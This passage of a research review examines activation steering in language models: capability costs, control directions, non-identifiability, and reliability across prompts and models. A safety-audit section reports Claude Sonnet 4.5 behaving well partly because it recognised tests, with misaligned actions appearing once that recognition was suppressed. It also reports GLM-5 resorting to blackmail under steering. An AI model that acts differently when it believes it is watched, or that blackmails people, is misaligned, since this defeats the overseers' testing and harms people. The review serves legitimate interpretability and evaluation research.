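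The budget protects only the abilities that its tests measure. Raj ran two further tests on the settings chosen with the 3-point budget. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 points, more than three times the budget. Only 14 of the 56 individual falls were statistically clear, partly because the test used just 64 questions. On Wikipedia text, perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse, increased by an average of 6.6 per cent.

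One possible reason for the large loss on GSM8K is that the model has to write out a solution, and an early mistake can make the later steps wrong. On the three protected tests, the model only has to choose an answer. Steering also caused Llama 3.1 8B to leave some answers unfinished, which such tests can't detect. When Raj steered it away from refusal, it failed to finish its answer on 7 of 24 open-ended prompts, even with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

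### Shared features or general disturbance

Two explanations could account for these losses. The steering vector may overlap with features that the model needs for other tasks, as the geometry of superposition would predict. In that case, a direction with less overlap could reduce the damage. Alternatively, adding any large vector may disrupt the model's computation, whatever concept the vector represents. Reducing that damage would require a smaller vector or adding it at fewer tokens.

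Reversing the vector helps to separate the two. Suppose steering at strength α changes a test score by

0.4α − 0.1α²

percentage points. The first term represents overlap with a useful feature, so it changes sign when α does. The second represents general disturbance and is a loss in either direction. At strengths of 1 and −1, the score changes by +0.3 and −0.5. At 10 and −10, it changes by −6 and −14. Half the difference between the last two results gives the overlap term, 4, and half their sum gives the disturbance, −10. A real response curve would be less simple, since overlapping features could also have effects that don't reverse neatly.

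At weak strengths, Yang and colleagues found the pattern expected from overlap. Some methods slightly raised Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on MMLU, and reversing the direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. If only the size of the push mattered, both directions would have had the same effect. But they report this test only for MMLU on the smaller model, and the gains were small, so the result doesn't explain the large losses at strengths that people would use to change behaviour.

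Those larger losses look more like disturbance. In Anthropic's study, strong steering in either direction reduced general knowledge, and the safe range was the same for all 29 latents despite their different meanings. In Raj's experiment, loss on ordinary text tended to increase more when the vector was longer relative to the residual stream (a rank correlation of 0.82). Taimeskhanov and colleagues had found that at small steering strengths this increase grows with the square of the strength, like the second term in the example.

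Overlap better explains side effects on related opinions and behaviours. The anti-abortion latent shifted answers about immigration in a particular direction at strengths that left general knowledge almost intact. Raj tested the effect of overlap directly by steering with the vector for one behaviour and measuring each of the other six, with every vector scaled to 20 per cent of the residual stream's typical length. Vectors that pointed in similar directions tended to move each other's behaviours the same way, but the rank correlation was only 0.29. The size of the overlap, ignoring its sign, had almost no relation to the size of the side effect (0.04). The angle between two vectors is therefore a weak guide to the direction of a side effect, and a developer still has to test the other behaviours to measure its size.

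## Showing that the effect comes from the named concept

A vector built to reduce sycophancy could make a model correct its users more often for several reasons. It may have made true statements more likely, or it may have made the model contradict whoever is speaking. It may reflect an incidental feature of the examples used to build it, such as a word that began every desired answer. Or it may have disrupted the model enough to interfere with its usual agreement. All four would raise the same score, so researchers compare the vector with control directions, which are other vectors added in the same way.

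### Why a random vector is a weak control

The usual control for a steering vector is a random vector of the same length. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) argue in *STEERCHECK* that changing the behaviour more than this control does not establish that the named concept caused the change, although researchers often draw that conclusion. They drew 320 random directions in Qwen3-14B, and nine in ten had a cosine between −0.022 and 0.024 with the steering vector tested. In a space with thousands of dimensions, such directions are nearly at right angles to every other concept's vector as well. A vector for bluntness, or for the word "No", might therefore outperform random ones just as easily as a vector against sycophancy.

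Two steering vectors of equal length can change a model's output by different amounts, because later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. A random vector may therefore have a weaker effect than the concept's vector only because it barely changes the output at all. To correct for this, Luo and colleagues scale every vector until it changes the model's output on neutral prompts by the same amount.

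They measure that change by KL divergence. If p(w) is the probability of the next token w without steering and q(w) its probability with steering, then

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(w) log(p(w)/q(w))

The sum covers the whole vocabulary and is zero only when steering leaves every probability unchanged. If a model gave two words a probability of 50 per cent each and steering raised one of them to 71 per cent, the divergence would be about 0.10. Luo and colleagues adjusted every vector so that its average divergence on neutral prompts, measured over 16 tokens, was between 0.09 and 0.11.

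A short derivation shows what this fixes. Let c be the strength, v the direction and κ the average divergence. Since κ is at its minimum of zero when c is zero, it has no term proportional to c, and for small pushes it grows with the square:

κ ≈ ½c² vᵀFv

F is the Fisher information, a matrix that records how sensitive the output probabilities are to a push in each direction. The behaviour score s changes by about c(v·∇s). Solving the first formula for c and substituting it gives

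Δs ≈ √(2κ) × (v·∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

With κ fixed, the result depends on how far a direction moves the behaviour for a given disturbance to neutral text. Suppose vᵀFv is 0.04 for one unit vector and 0.0004 for another. They need strengths of about 2.2 and 22 to reach a κ of 0.1. At equal strengths, the first would produce a hundred times the divergence of the second.

The formulas are approximations, so Luo and colleagues searched for each strength by running the model. They used only the neutral prompts for this search, which kept them from tuning the strengths to the behaviour score. The match still depends on which prompts count as neutral.

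### Three kinds of control direction

The vector under test came from contrastive activation addition on prompts about sycophancy. Luo and colleagues added it at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B and measured how far it shifted the model's preference between two fixed answers on 128 questions. They compared it with 960 controls, 320 of each kind:

- Random directions, with no connection to the examples.
- Random mixtures of the top eight principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most.
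- Sign-randomised directions, which they built from the same pairs of examples as the real vector, but with a coin toss for each pair to decide which activation to subtract from the other.

Sign-randomisation is meant to remove the concept while building the vector in otherwise the same way. If half the pairs push towards agreement and half push away from it, their average should have no consistent meaning.

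The real vector raised the score by 4.23 on average. The table shows how the controls compared. Its second column gives the effect that only the strongest 5 per cent of each group exceeded.

| Control | Effect at the 95th percentile | Controls above 4.23 | Adjusted p | Cosine of at least 0.5 with the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.0094 | 0% |
| Principal components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.0094 | 7.8% |
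| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | 25.3% |

Luo and colleagues had set the limit for p at 0.01 before seeing the results, and by that limit the real vector beat the random and principal-component controls but not the sign-randomised ones. To get each p-value, they counted the controls that did at least as well as the real vector, added one and divided by 321. They then corrected for making three comparisons by multiplying the smallest p by three, the next by two and the largest by one. Four sign-randomised controls did at least as well as the real vector, which gives 5/321, or 0.0156. This was the largest p, so the correction left it unchanged. If only two of these controls had done as well, p would have been 3/321, or 0.0093, and the vector would have passed.

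### When the control contains the vector

The four controls that beat the real vector were largely copies of it, with cosine similarities of 0.80, 0.86, 0.87 and 0.93. About one in twenty of the sign-randomised directions had a cosine similarity of 0.9 or more with the real vector.

Coin tosses rarely cancel exactly. If every pair of examples gave the same difference, any imbalance between heads and tails would leave a vector pointing along the original direction or exactly opposite to it. Scaling the vector up to the required divergence then restores its strength. Real differences vary, and Luo and colleagues estimate the spread of the cosines from

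A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where dᵢ is the difference for one pair, u is the average direction scaled to length one, and rms is the root mean square over all the pairs. A is larger when the individual differences lie mostly along their average. Here it was 0.61, close to the measured standard deviation of 0.58. Adding more pairs wouldn't necessarily help, because it shrinks the leftover component and the whole vector at the same rate.

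In simulations with three sets of examples and seven layers per set, the standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92. All three sets came from two related series of Qwen models, so other models may differ. Computing A requires only the stored activations, so a researcher can check how much of the real vector such a control retains before running any steering experiment.

The overlap makes the sign-randomised comparison hard to pass, but Luo and colleagues don't claim that it makes the test invalid. The test's validity depends instead on exchangeability, the assumption that swapping the two members of a pair would make no systematic difference if the concept had no effect. Their examples give some reason to doubt this assumption, because the answer that resists sycophancy always begins with "No" and the sycophantic one with "Yes". A vector that encoded only the word "No" could therefore beat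 all three kinds of control. Comparing directions can't expose this flaw in the examples, but changing the form of the answers can, as in Gao and colleagues' test with reassigned letters.

Luo and colleagues also plotted the effect of all 960 controls against their cosine with the real vector. Directions with a cosine of about 0.3 had 73 per cent of the real vector's effect, and those near 0.5 had 85 per cent. Even the random directions had an average effect of 1.12, or 26 per cent of the real vector's. So a vector can have a larger effect than every random control without being the only direction that produces the behaviour, or the best one.

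General disturbance is still a poor explanation for most of the effect. Reversing the vector changed the score by −3.90 instead of +4.23, so nearly all of the effect depends on the vector's direction.

### What the full test showed

In the full test, Luo and colleagues also checked the questions on which steering did worst. They took the seventh-lowest of the 128 changes, which roughly marks the bottom 5 per cent, and required it to beat the controls too. It was −1.5, and the vector failed against all three groups of controls. Nearly all the random directions did at least as well by this measure. So although the average gain was 4.23, steering moved the model the wrong way on some questions.

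To find out whether any vector could pass, they later tested one vector for continuing English text in French and another for reducing toxic language. They used 512 questions, 999 controls of each kind, and a sign-randomisation modified to balance positive and negative signs. The French vector passed the full test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, while the toxicity vector passed only in DeepSeek. None of these three passes held under a check that allowed for a slight departure from exchangeability.

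Luo and colleagues say the anti-sycophancy vector's failure means that they did not establish a specific effect, not that there was none. They don't know how likely a vector with a real effect is to meet the worst-case requirement. They compared the cosines after seeing the results, and only for one behaviour at one layer of one model.

### Correcting errors or contradicting the user

A further experiment separated factual correction from general disagreement. For each of 64 facts, the user stated it wrongly in one prompt and correctly in a matching prompt. A vector that favours the truth should help the model correct the wrong statement without making it dispute the correct one.

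Luo and colleagues scored Qwen and DeepSeek in two ways, by the probabilities of complete answer choices and by those of correct and incorrect continuations. When the user was mistaken, steering improved the score in all four combinations of model and scoring method. When the user was right, the score fell in every combination except Qwen with answer choices, as it would if the vector made the model oppose its users. Testing only mistaken users would have missed these declines.

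Written answers gave a different result. Three people rated 1,368 responses and agreed almost perfectly. In DeepSeek, steering raised the share of answers with the correct fact by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong, and did not lower it when the user was right. In Qwen, which had the best probability score, the gain when the user was wrong was only 1.6 points and could have been due to chance.

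A language model, Gemma 3 27B, also labelled the written answers, but its labels agreed poorly with the human ones. Its macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the categories, was 0.562, below the required 0.80. Luo and colleagues therefore treated its 246,528 labels as descriptive only. People couldn't rate the answers for every control direction, so no one has tested whether the effect in written answers is specific to the named concept.

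### Different vectors with the same effect

Even a vector that outperforms every control may not be the direction the model itself uses. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue that a model's behaviour can't identify a unique steering vector, because infinitely many others would produce the same output.

Their proof uses the Jacobian J, a matrix that gives the sensitivity of each token's score to each number in the activation. For a small push, the token scores change by approximately

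αJv

If some vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, adding it to v makes no difference:

J(v + v₀) = Jv

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and later layers respond only to the first. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) then have identical effects, although the angle between them is almost 79 degrees, so no test of the output could show which one matches the model's representation of the concept.

The stated assumptions are mild. The network must be differentiable almost everywhere, the prompts must be varied enough to reveal the concept, and at least some pushes must change the output. But the argument also needs the linear approximation to hold and some v₀ to have no effect on the output. Language models have many more tokens in their vocabulary than numbers in an activation, so J could map every direction to at least a small change in the output. J also changes from prompt to prompt, and the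 proof doesn't show that the same v₀ has no effect on any prompt, which it would need to be undetectable in general.

The experiments don't settle this. Venkatesh and Kurapath found that the activations from 200 prompts varied mainly along about 60 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B, and they treated the remaining directions as inert. But if each prompt supplied one activation, 200 prompts could reveal variation in at most 199 directions. Guo and colleagues had also shown that a model can respond when its activations are pushed in directions along which they don't naturally vary. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't confirm that their inert directions are the ones that have no effect under J.

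They then changed steering vectors for traits such as formality and politeness by adding random vectors at right angles to them. Classifiers detected little difference in the text, with an average effect size of 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen2.5 3B. But the random vectors had a length of one, and the steering vectors weren't scaled to match. If a steering vector had a length of 10, adding a random vector would turn it by less than 6 degrees.

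In a separate test, the added vectors had the same length as the steering vectors. They moved the token scores 54 to 84 per cent as far as the original steering did in Llama, and 85 to 105 per cent as far in Qwen, so they were not inert.

Venkatesh and Kurapath still regard this as evidence of equivalence, because replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the scores further than adding a perpendicular vector did. The smaller shift was 0.47 to 0.73 times the larger one. Geometry alone could explain much of this difference. Adding a perpendicular vector of length L moves the activation by L, while replacing a vector of length L with a perpendicular one of the same length moves it by √2 L. A model that responded equally to every direction would therefore give a ratio of 0.71, and the ratios for Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73.

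The general warning holds despite these objections, because it doesn't require exact equivalence. Luo and colleagues' controls with a cosine of only 0.3 had most of the real vector's effect, and Makelov and colleagues showed that an intervention can succeed through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Venkatesh and Kurapath accept that steering changes behaviour, but they object to inferring that a successful vector represents the concept.

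They suggest that extra constraints, such as sparsity, might single out one direction, but they didn't test any. Sparsity hasn't been enough for autoencoders, which can learn quite different latents with different random seeds. Gao and colleagues treat non-identifiability as a separate problem, because they kept each vector fixed and studied what it changed.

### Controls in a safety audit

Confirming that the named concept caused the effect matters most when a developer uses steering as evidence about a model's safety. Anthropic used steering this way in its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025). In tests that gave the model an opportunity to misbehave, it often wrote that it was probably being tested. Its good behaviour might therefore have depended on recognising the test, so Anthropic tried to suppress that recognition.

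The researchers chose ten autoencoder latents, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content", and four vectors from contrasting prompts, such as one describing a test and another describing a conversation. They subtracted each vector at every token while the model worked through 100 invented scenarios. As controls, they used ten random latents, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones.

Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the scenario might be a test in over 80 per cent of cases and never took a misaligned action. Suppressing any of the 14 vectors made such remarks less common, and suppressing some of them also produced misaligned actions, in at most 8 to 9 per cent of scenarios. The random latents reduced the remarks by less and produced no misaligned actions. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on its awareness of being tested. The effect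 varied between tests, and the rate of misaligned actions stayed at zero on one about financial crimes.

Random latents are a better control than random numbers because an autoencoder learned them from the model's activations. But with only ten latents, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09, even if one chosen vector beats them all, and Anthropic was looking at the strongest of several vectors. Although the latents had equal lengths, they may not have disturbed the model equally. The lengths of the four contrast vectors weren't standardised, so the random latents weren't matched controls for them.

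Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes another set of experiments on suppressing evaluation awareness. The UK AI Security Institute then tried Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, a model with public weights, in a scenario where the model can resort to blackmail. The results were less reassuring, according to Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary of the team's post. A control vector made from the sentences "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and "She placed the book on the top shelf" reportedly changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector for evaluation awareness did. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led the model to say it was being tested and refrain.

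If that account is accurate, unrelated contrasts can be a much stricter control than random latents, though the two experiments used different models and scenarios. Raj had similarly found that the overlap between two behaviour vectors barely predicted how much steering with one would change the behaviour associated with the other. According to Smith, the institute's team still thought Anthropic's experiments had probably detected a real effect of evaluation awareness, but wanted more work done before anyone relied on those experiments.

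Unrelated controls also can't separate concepts that are close in meaning. Anthropic could not rule out that its vectors combined awareness of being tested with ethical behaviour, even though the vectors' labels and prompts didn't mention ethics. A discussion of the LessWrong post *steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* raises a related problem. The post's vector contrasts an automated grader with a human reviewer, so bad behaviour could result from moving towards the grader or away from the human. Testing the grader and the human separately against a neutral text would help distinguish these two causes.

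A similar ambiguity arises with Claude Mythos Preview, whose misaligned behaviour Anthropic studied using emotion vectors and autoencoder latents. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) points out that Anthropic did not report both kinds of evidence together for the episodes that matter most to alignment, and proposes a test to distinguish between two explanations.

Anthropic also looked for evidence that didn't depend on steering. The researchers sampled ten responses to each of the 100 scenarios from an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked whether four of the latents were naturally more active when the model behaved well. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the latents distinguished good behaviour from bad slightly better than chance. This supports the idea that they play a role in the model's ordinary behaviour, which steering alone could not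 show, but they accounted for only a small part of the variation.

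## Whether the effect repeats across prompts, concepts and models

An average effect can hide prompts on which steering does the opposite of what researchers intend. Suppose a vector raises the score for a behaviour by 1 on seven of ten prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other three. The average change is +0.4, the same as if the vector had raised the score by 0.4 on every prompt. Testing more prompts doesn't reveal the difference if researchers report only the average. With 1,000 prompts in the same proportions, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.34 to 0.46, even though the vector lowered the score on 300 prompts.

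### Prompts that move the wrong way

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) say they were the first to analyse this variation example by example. They built contrastive activation addition (CAA) vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's personality and attitudes, and tested the vectors on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question they computed the propensity, which is the log-probability of the answer that shows the behaviour minus that of the other answer.

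They steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line to the propensities, and called its slope the steerability. If the propensity is −2 at a strength of −1, 0 without steering and 1 at a strength of 1, the slope is 1.5. A negative slope means stronger steering makes the behaviour less likely.

The slopes varied widely within every set of questions. In several sets, almost half the questions had a negative slope, meaning the vector steered the model the wrong way. A vector with no consistent effect would also do this on about half the questions. Some sets split into two clusters, and in some of those the vector had the intended effect on one cluster and the opposite effect on the other.

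The form of the answers explained part of the variation. In Gao and colleagues' training examples, each letter had a fixed meaning, and their vectors followed the letters. Tan and colleagues randomised which letter marked the behaviour, and whether "Yes" or "No" did, but the same vector still often worked better when one particular letter or word was the target. Steering towards "Yes" was generally easier than towards "No", but the easier letter differed between sets. These differences accounted for much of the variance in some sets and little in others.

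This differs from a model's ordinary preference for, say, option A. A fixed preference adds the same amount to the propensity at every steering strength, so it doesn't change the slope, and correcting for it would not make steering more even.

### Changed prompts

Tan and colleagues also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either in the system prompt or before the user's question. Vectors that worked well with the original prompts usually worked well with the changed ones, with a rank correlation across question sets of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. But steering was weaker on average after the change, especially in Qwen, and some vectors transferred badly.

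Vectors tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. The relationship was weak, with correlations of −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen between the difference in behaviour and the share of the effect that transferred. This tendency is awkward in practice because people often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

Effects repeat more reliably on new questions of the same kind. Raj found a rank correlation of 0.945 between the effects measured while choosing settings and those on unseen questions, although many of the settings did not stay within their limits on lost capability.

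### Predicting which vectors will work

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) looked for the cause of unreliable steering in the examples used to build the vectors. The researchers tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 question sets. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3 to 50 per cent across sets. A shortage of examples can't explain this, because they built each vector from 250 examples, and vectors built from different samples of 200 or more had cosine similarities above 0.99.

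They measured how well each training difference dᵢ, between an activation with the behaviour and one without, agreed with the vector v:

agreement = average of cos(v, dᵢ)

Suppose every difference for one behaviour is (1, 0), and for a second behaviour half the differences are (1, 3) and half are (1, −3). Both sets average to (1, 0), so they give the same steering vector. The agreement is 1 for the first behaviour but only 0.32 for the second, where the vector describes every example poorly.

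They also measured how well the vector separates the two kinds of activation. After projecting the activations onto the line between the two averages, they computed

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages with and without the behaviour, and σ₊ and σ₋ are the standard deviations. If the averages are at 1 and −1, standard deviations of 0.5 give a d′ of 4, and standard deviations of 2 give a d′ of 1. With bell-shaped distributions, about 2 per cent of the activations would fall on the wrong side of the midpoint in the first case and 31 per cent in the second.

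Question sets with higher agreement and better separation had larger steering effects and fewer questions where steering shifted the answer in the wrong direction. Braun and colleagues concluded that steering is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour. In the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) attributes the unreliability to the method, arguing that one constant vector is too simple to capture representations that are often non-linear. The results fit that explanation, but Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the model could instead have a clean direction that the training questions fail to bring out consistently.

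These predictors have since held up on newer models. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families on 38 sets of multiple-choice questions. Agreement had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.82 with steerability, depending on the model. A signal-to-noise ratio did slightly better overall, at 0.69 to 0.82:

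ratio = ‖v‖² / (total variance with the behaviour + total variance without it)

Both correlations stayed at 0.65 or higher after the researchers controlled for differences between question sets or layers. The number of dimensions the training differences occupied was a much weaker predictor. When Robertson and colleagues searched for the best layer and strength, concepts with less consistent directions also had lower best scores.

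The newer study confirms only part of the earlier result. Bhattarai and Alhanai predicted the slope of the average propensity, not the share of questions on which steering backfires, so they did not test whether agreement predicts reliability from one question to the next. Differences in steering strength may also explain some of the correlation, because unless researchers scale the vectors to a common length, a longer vector has a higher signal-to-noise ratio and also changes the activations more at the same multiplier.

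Bhattarai and Alhanai tested the ratio on artificial activations, mixing a known direction with other features and building a vector from the result. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between that vector and the true direction, and almost none with the largest overlap between features. A low ratio may therefore indicate that other features in the examples have contaminated the vector.

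High agreement makes the sign-randomised controls that Luo and colleagues used more similar to the vector or its reverse, which makes them less useful for testing whether an effect is specific to the concept. This control may therefore be least informative for the behaviours that are easiest to steer.

### Building the vector from other activations

Braun and colleagues compared seven ways of collecting activations for the same behaviour, varying whether the prompt contained the answer, an instruction or five worked examples. The resulting vectors had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, so some were almost at right angles. All seven kinds still increased the intended behaviour on average, and none was clearly best. Each kind also moved 29 to 43 per cent of questions the wrong way.

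According to Luo and colleagues, Ye and co-authors (2026) found that changing only the source of the activations can change whether steering succeeds. The two findings are compatible because similar averages over 36 behaviours can hide large differences for a single behaviour. Gao and colleagues' experiments include such a case, in which taking the activations before the model had read the answer options removed most of the vector's effect.

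### One setting under six kinds of stress

Someone who deploys a steered model can't readjust the vector for every prompt. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, a benchmark from March 2026, therefore choose one layer and strength for each method and model and keep them fixed. They try a range of strengths on separate calibration questions from several datasets and select the one that gives the highest overall probability to the target answers. They then test that setting under six changes:

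- They build the vector from only 10 per cent of the examples.
- They tell the model that a governance body is evaluating it.
- They add a rule that may conflict with the steering, such as always siding with humans.
- They label the options 1 and 2 instead of A and B.
- They translate the questions into Chinese.
- They encode the questions in Base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters, digits and symbols.

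To pass the control test, a method must give the target answer an average probability of at least 0.70, at least 0.15 more than the unsteered model does. It must also choose that answer on at least 5 per cent more of the questions, and the variance of its effect between questions can't exceed 0.02. The capability test allows a loss of 2 percentage points on general benchmarks. For the robustness test, Ding and colleagues compute

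retention = probability of the target answer under stress / probability under normal conditions

and require at least 0.80 under the worst of the six changes.

Some apparent successes failed the control test. In Llama 2 7B Chat, CAA raised the average probability of the hallucination answer from 0.59 to 0.78, but the effect varied too much between questions. (The paper's results for corrigibility in this model are identical, so one set may be a copying error.) In Gemma 7B, CAA raised the same score from 0.66 to 0.80, which fell 0.01 short of the required gain. None of the clean results, across eight behaviours, four methods and four models, meets every threshold for control.

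Ding and colleagues tested refusal under the full set of stresses, using CAA and inference-time intervention (ITI), which here takes its direction from a linear classifier. The table shows the average probability of the target answer and the lowest retention.

| Model and method | Unsteered | Steered | Steered, Base64 | Lowest retention | Lowest without Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, CAA | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
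| Llama 2 7B, ITI | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Llama 2 13B, CAA | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Llama 2 13B, ITI | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, CAA | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ITI | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 7B, CAA | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 7B, ITI | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.86 |

CAA passed the capability test in all four models and ITI in none. Only CAA in Gemma 7B passed the robustness test.

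We can learn little from that pass or from most of the failures, because every method scored near chance under Base64, which is about 0.5 with two possible answers. The models probably couldn't read the encoded questions, and if so, there was no behaviour to steer. Gemma passed only because its normal score was low. A method that normally scores below 0.625 can drop to 0.5 and still retain 80 per cent of its score. Without Base64, seven of the eight combinations would have passed.

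Retention also mixes the effect of steering with the model's own tendencies, because the stress results don't include an unsteered model. Suppose steering raises the probability of refusal from 0.60 to 0.75 under normal conditions, while a role prompt brings both the steered and the unsteered model to 0.70. Retention is then 93 per cent (0.70/0.75), even though steering has no effect under the role prompt. A better measure would divide steering's gain over the unsteered model under stress by its gain under normal conditions, as Yang and colleagues did when they compared languages.

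Ding and colleagues also report three diagnostic measures. "Align", despite its name, is the average size of the change that steering causes in later activations. Directional consistency is the average cosine similarity between that change on each question and the average change. Feature overlap is the absolute cosine similarity between the steering vector and a direction that favours correct answers on capability tests.

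They interpret the diagnostics as evidence that steering often depends on the prompt instead of producing a stable shift in direction. But under Base64, the changes in direction became more consistent both for ITI in Llama 2 13B, which failed the robustness test (from 0.60 to 0.91), and for CAA in Gemma, which passed (from 0.75 to 0.95). The consistency measure therefore didn't separate the failure from the pass.

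The overlap measure has a similar problem. In Llama 2 7B, ITI lowered general accuracy by 11 percentage points, while CAA did not lower it. Ding and colleagues point to ITI's greater overlap with capability, but the overlaps were close, at 0.086 for ITI and 0.078 for CAA. ITI also changed the later activations about 64 times as much as CAA did, which seems a likelier cause of the drop in accuracy.

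### New data and other models

Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability depends mostly on the dataset, because question sets that worked well in Llama tended to work well in Qwen. The rank correlation between the two models was 0.77 with the original prompts and 0.59 with the changed ones, so the rankings still differed considerably between models. Luo and colleagues cite that study and *Steering off Course* (Da Silva et al., 2025) as evidence that steering vectors vary across models and methods.

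Luo and colleagues also tested their own vectors for reducing sycophancy on an independent set of questions. The shift in the models' preferences carried over only in Qwen, and the improvement in accuracy did not carry over in any of the cases they had selected. So a vector that looks specific and effective on one set of questions may do little on another set about the same behaviour.

An effect can also carry over while becoming less specific. In SteerScope's results for other languages, for example, the concept appeared about as strongly as in English, but the responses became less relevant. Goyal and Daumé III (2026) study this loss of specificity by comparing behaviour in general, control and shifted conditions, according to Luo and colleagues.

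Most of the evidence on reliability comes from small and fairly old models. Tan et al., Braun et al. and Ding et al. used models from 2023 and 2024, none with more than 14 billion parameters. Bhattarai and Alhanai's models are newer but no larger. All four groups steered with vectors built from labelled examples and scored multiple-choice answers, so their results provide little evidence about open-ended writing or autoencoder latents. Those latents can also change with the training seed.
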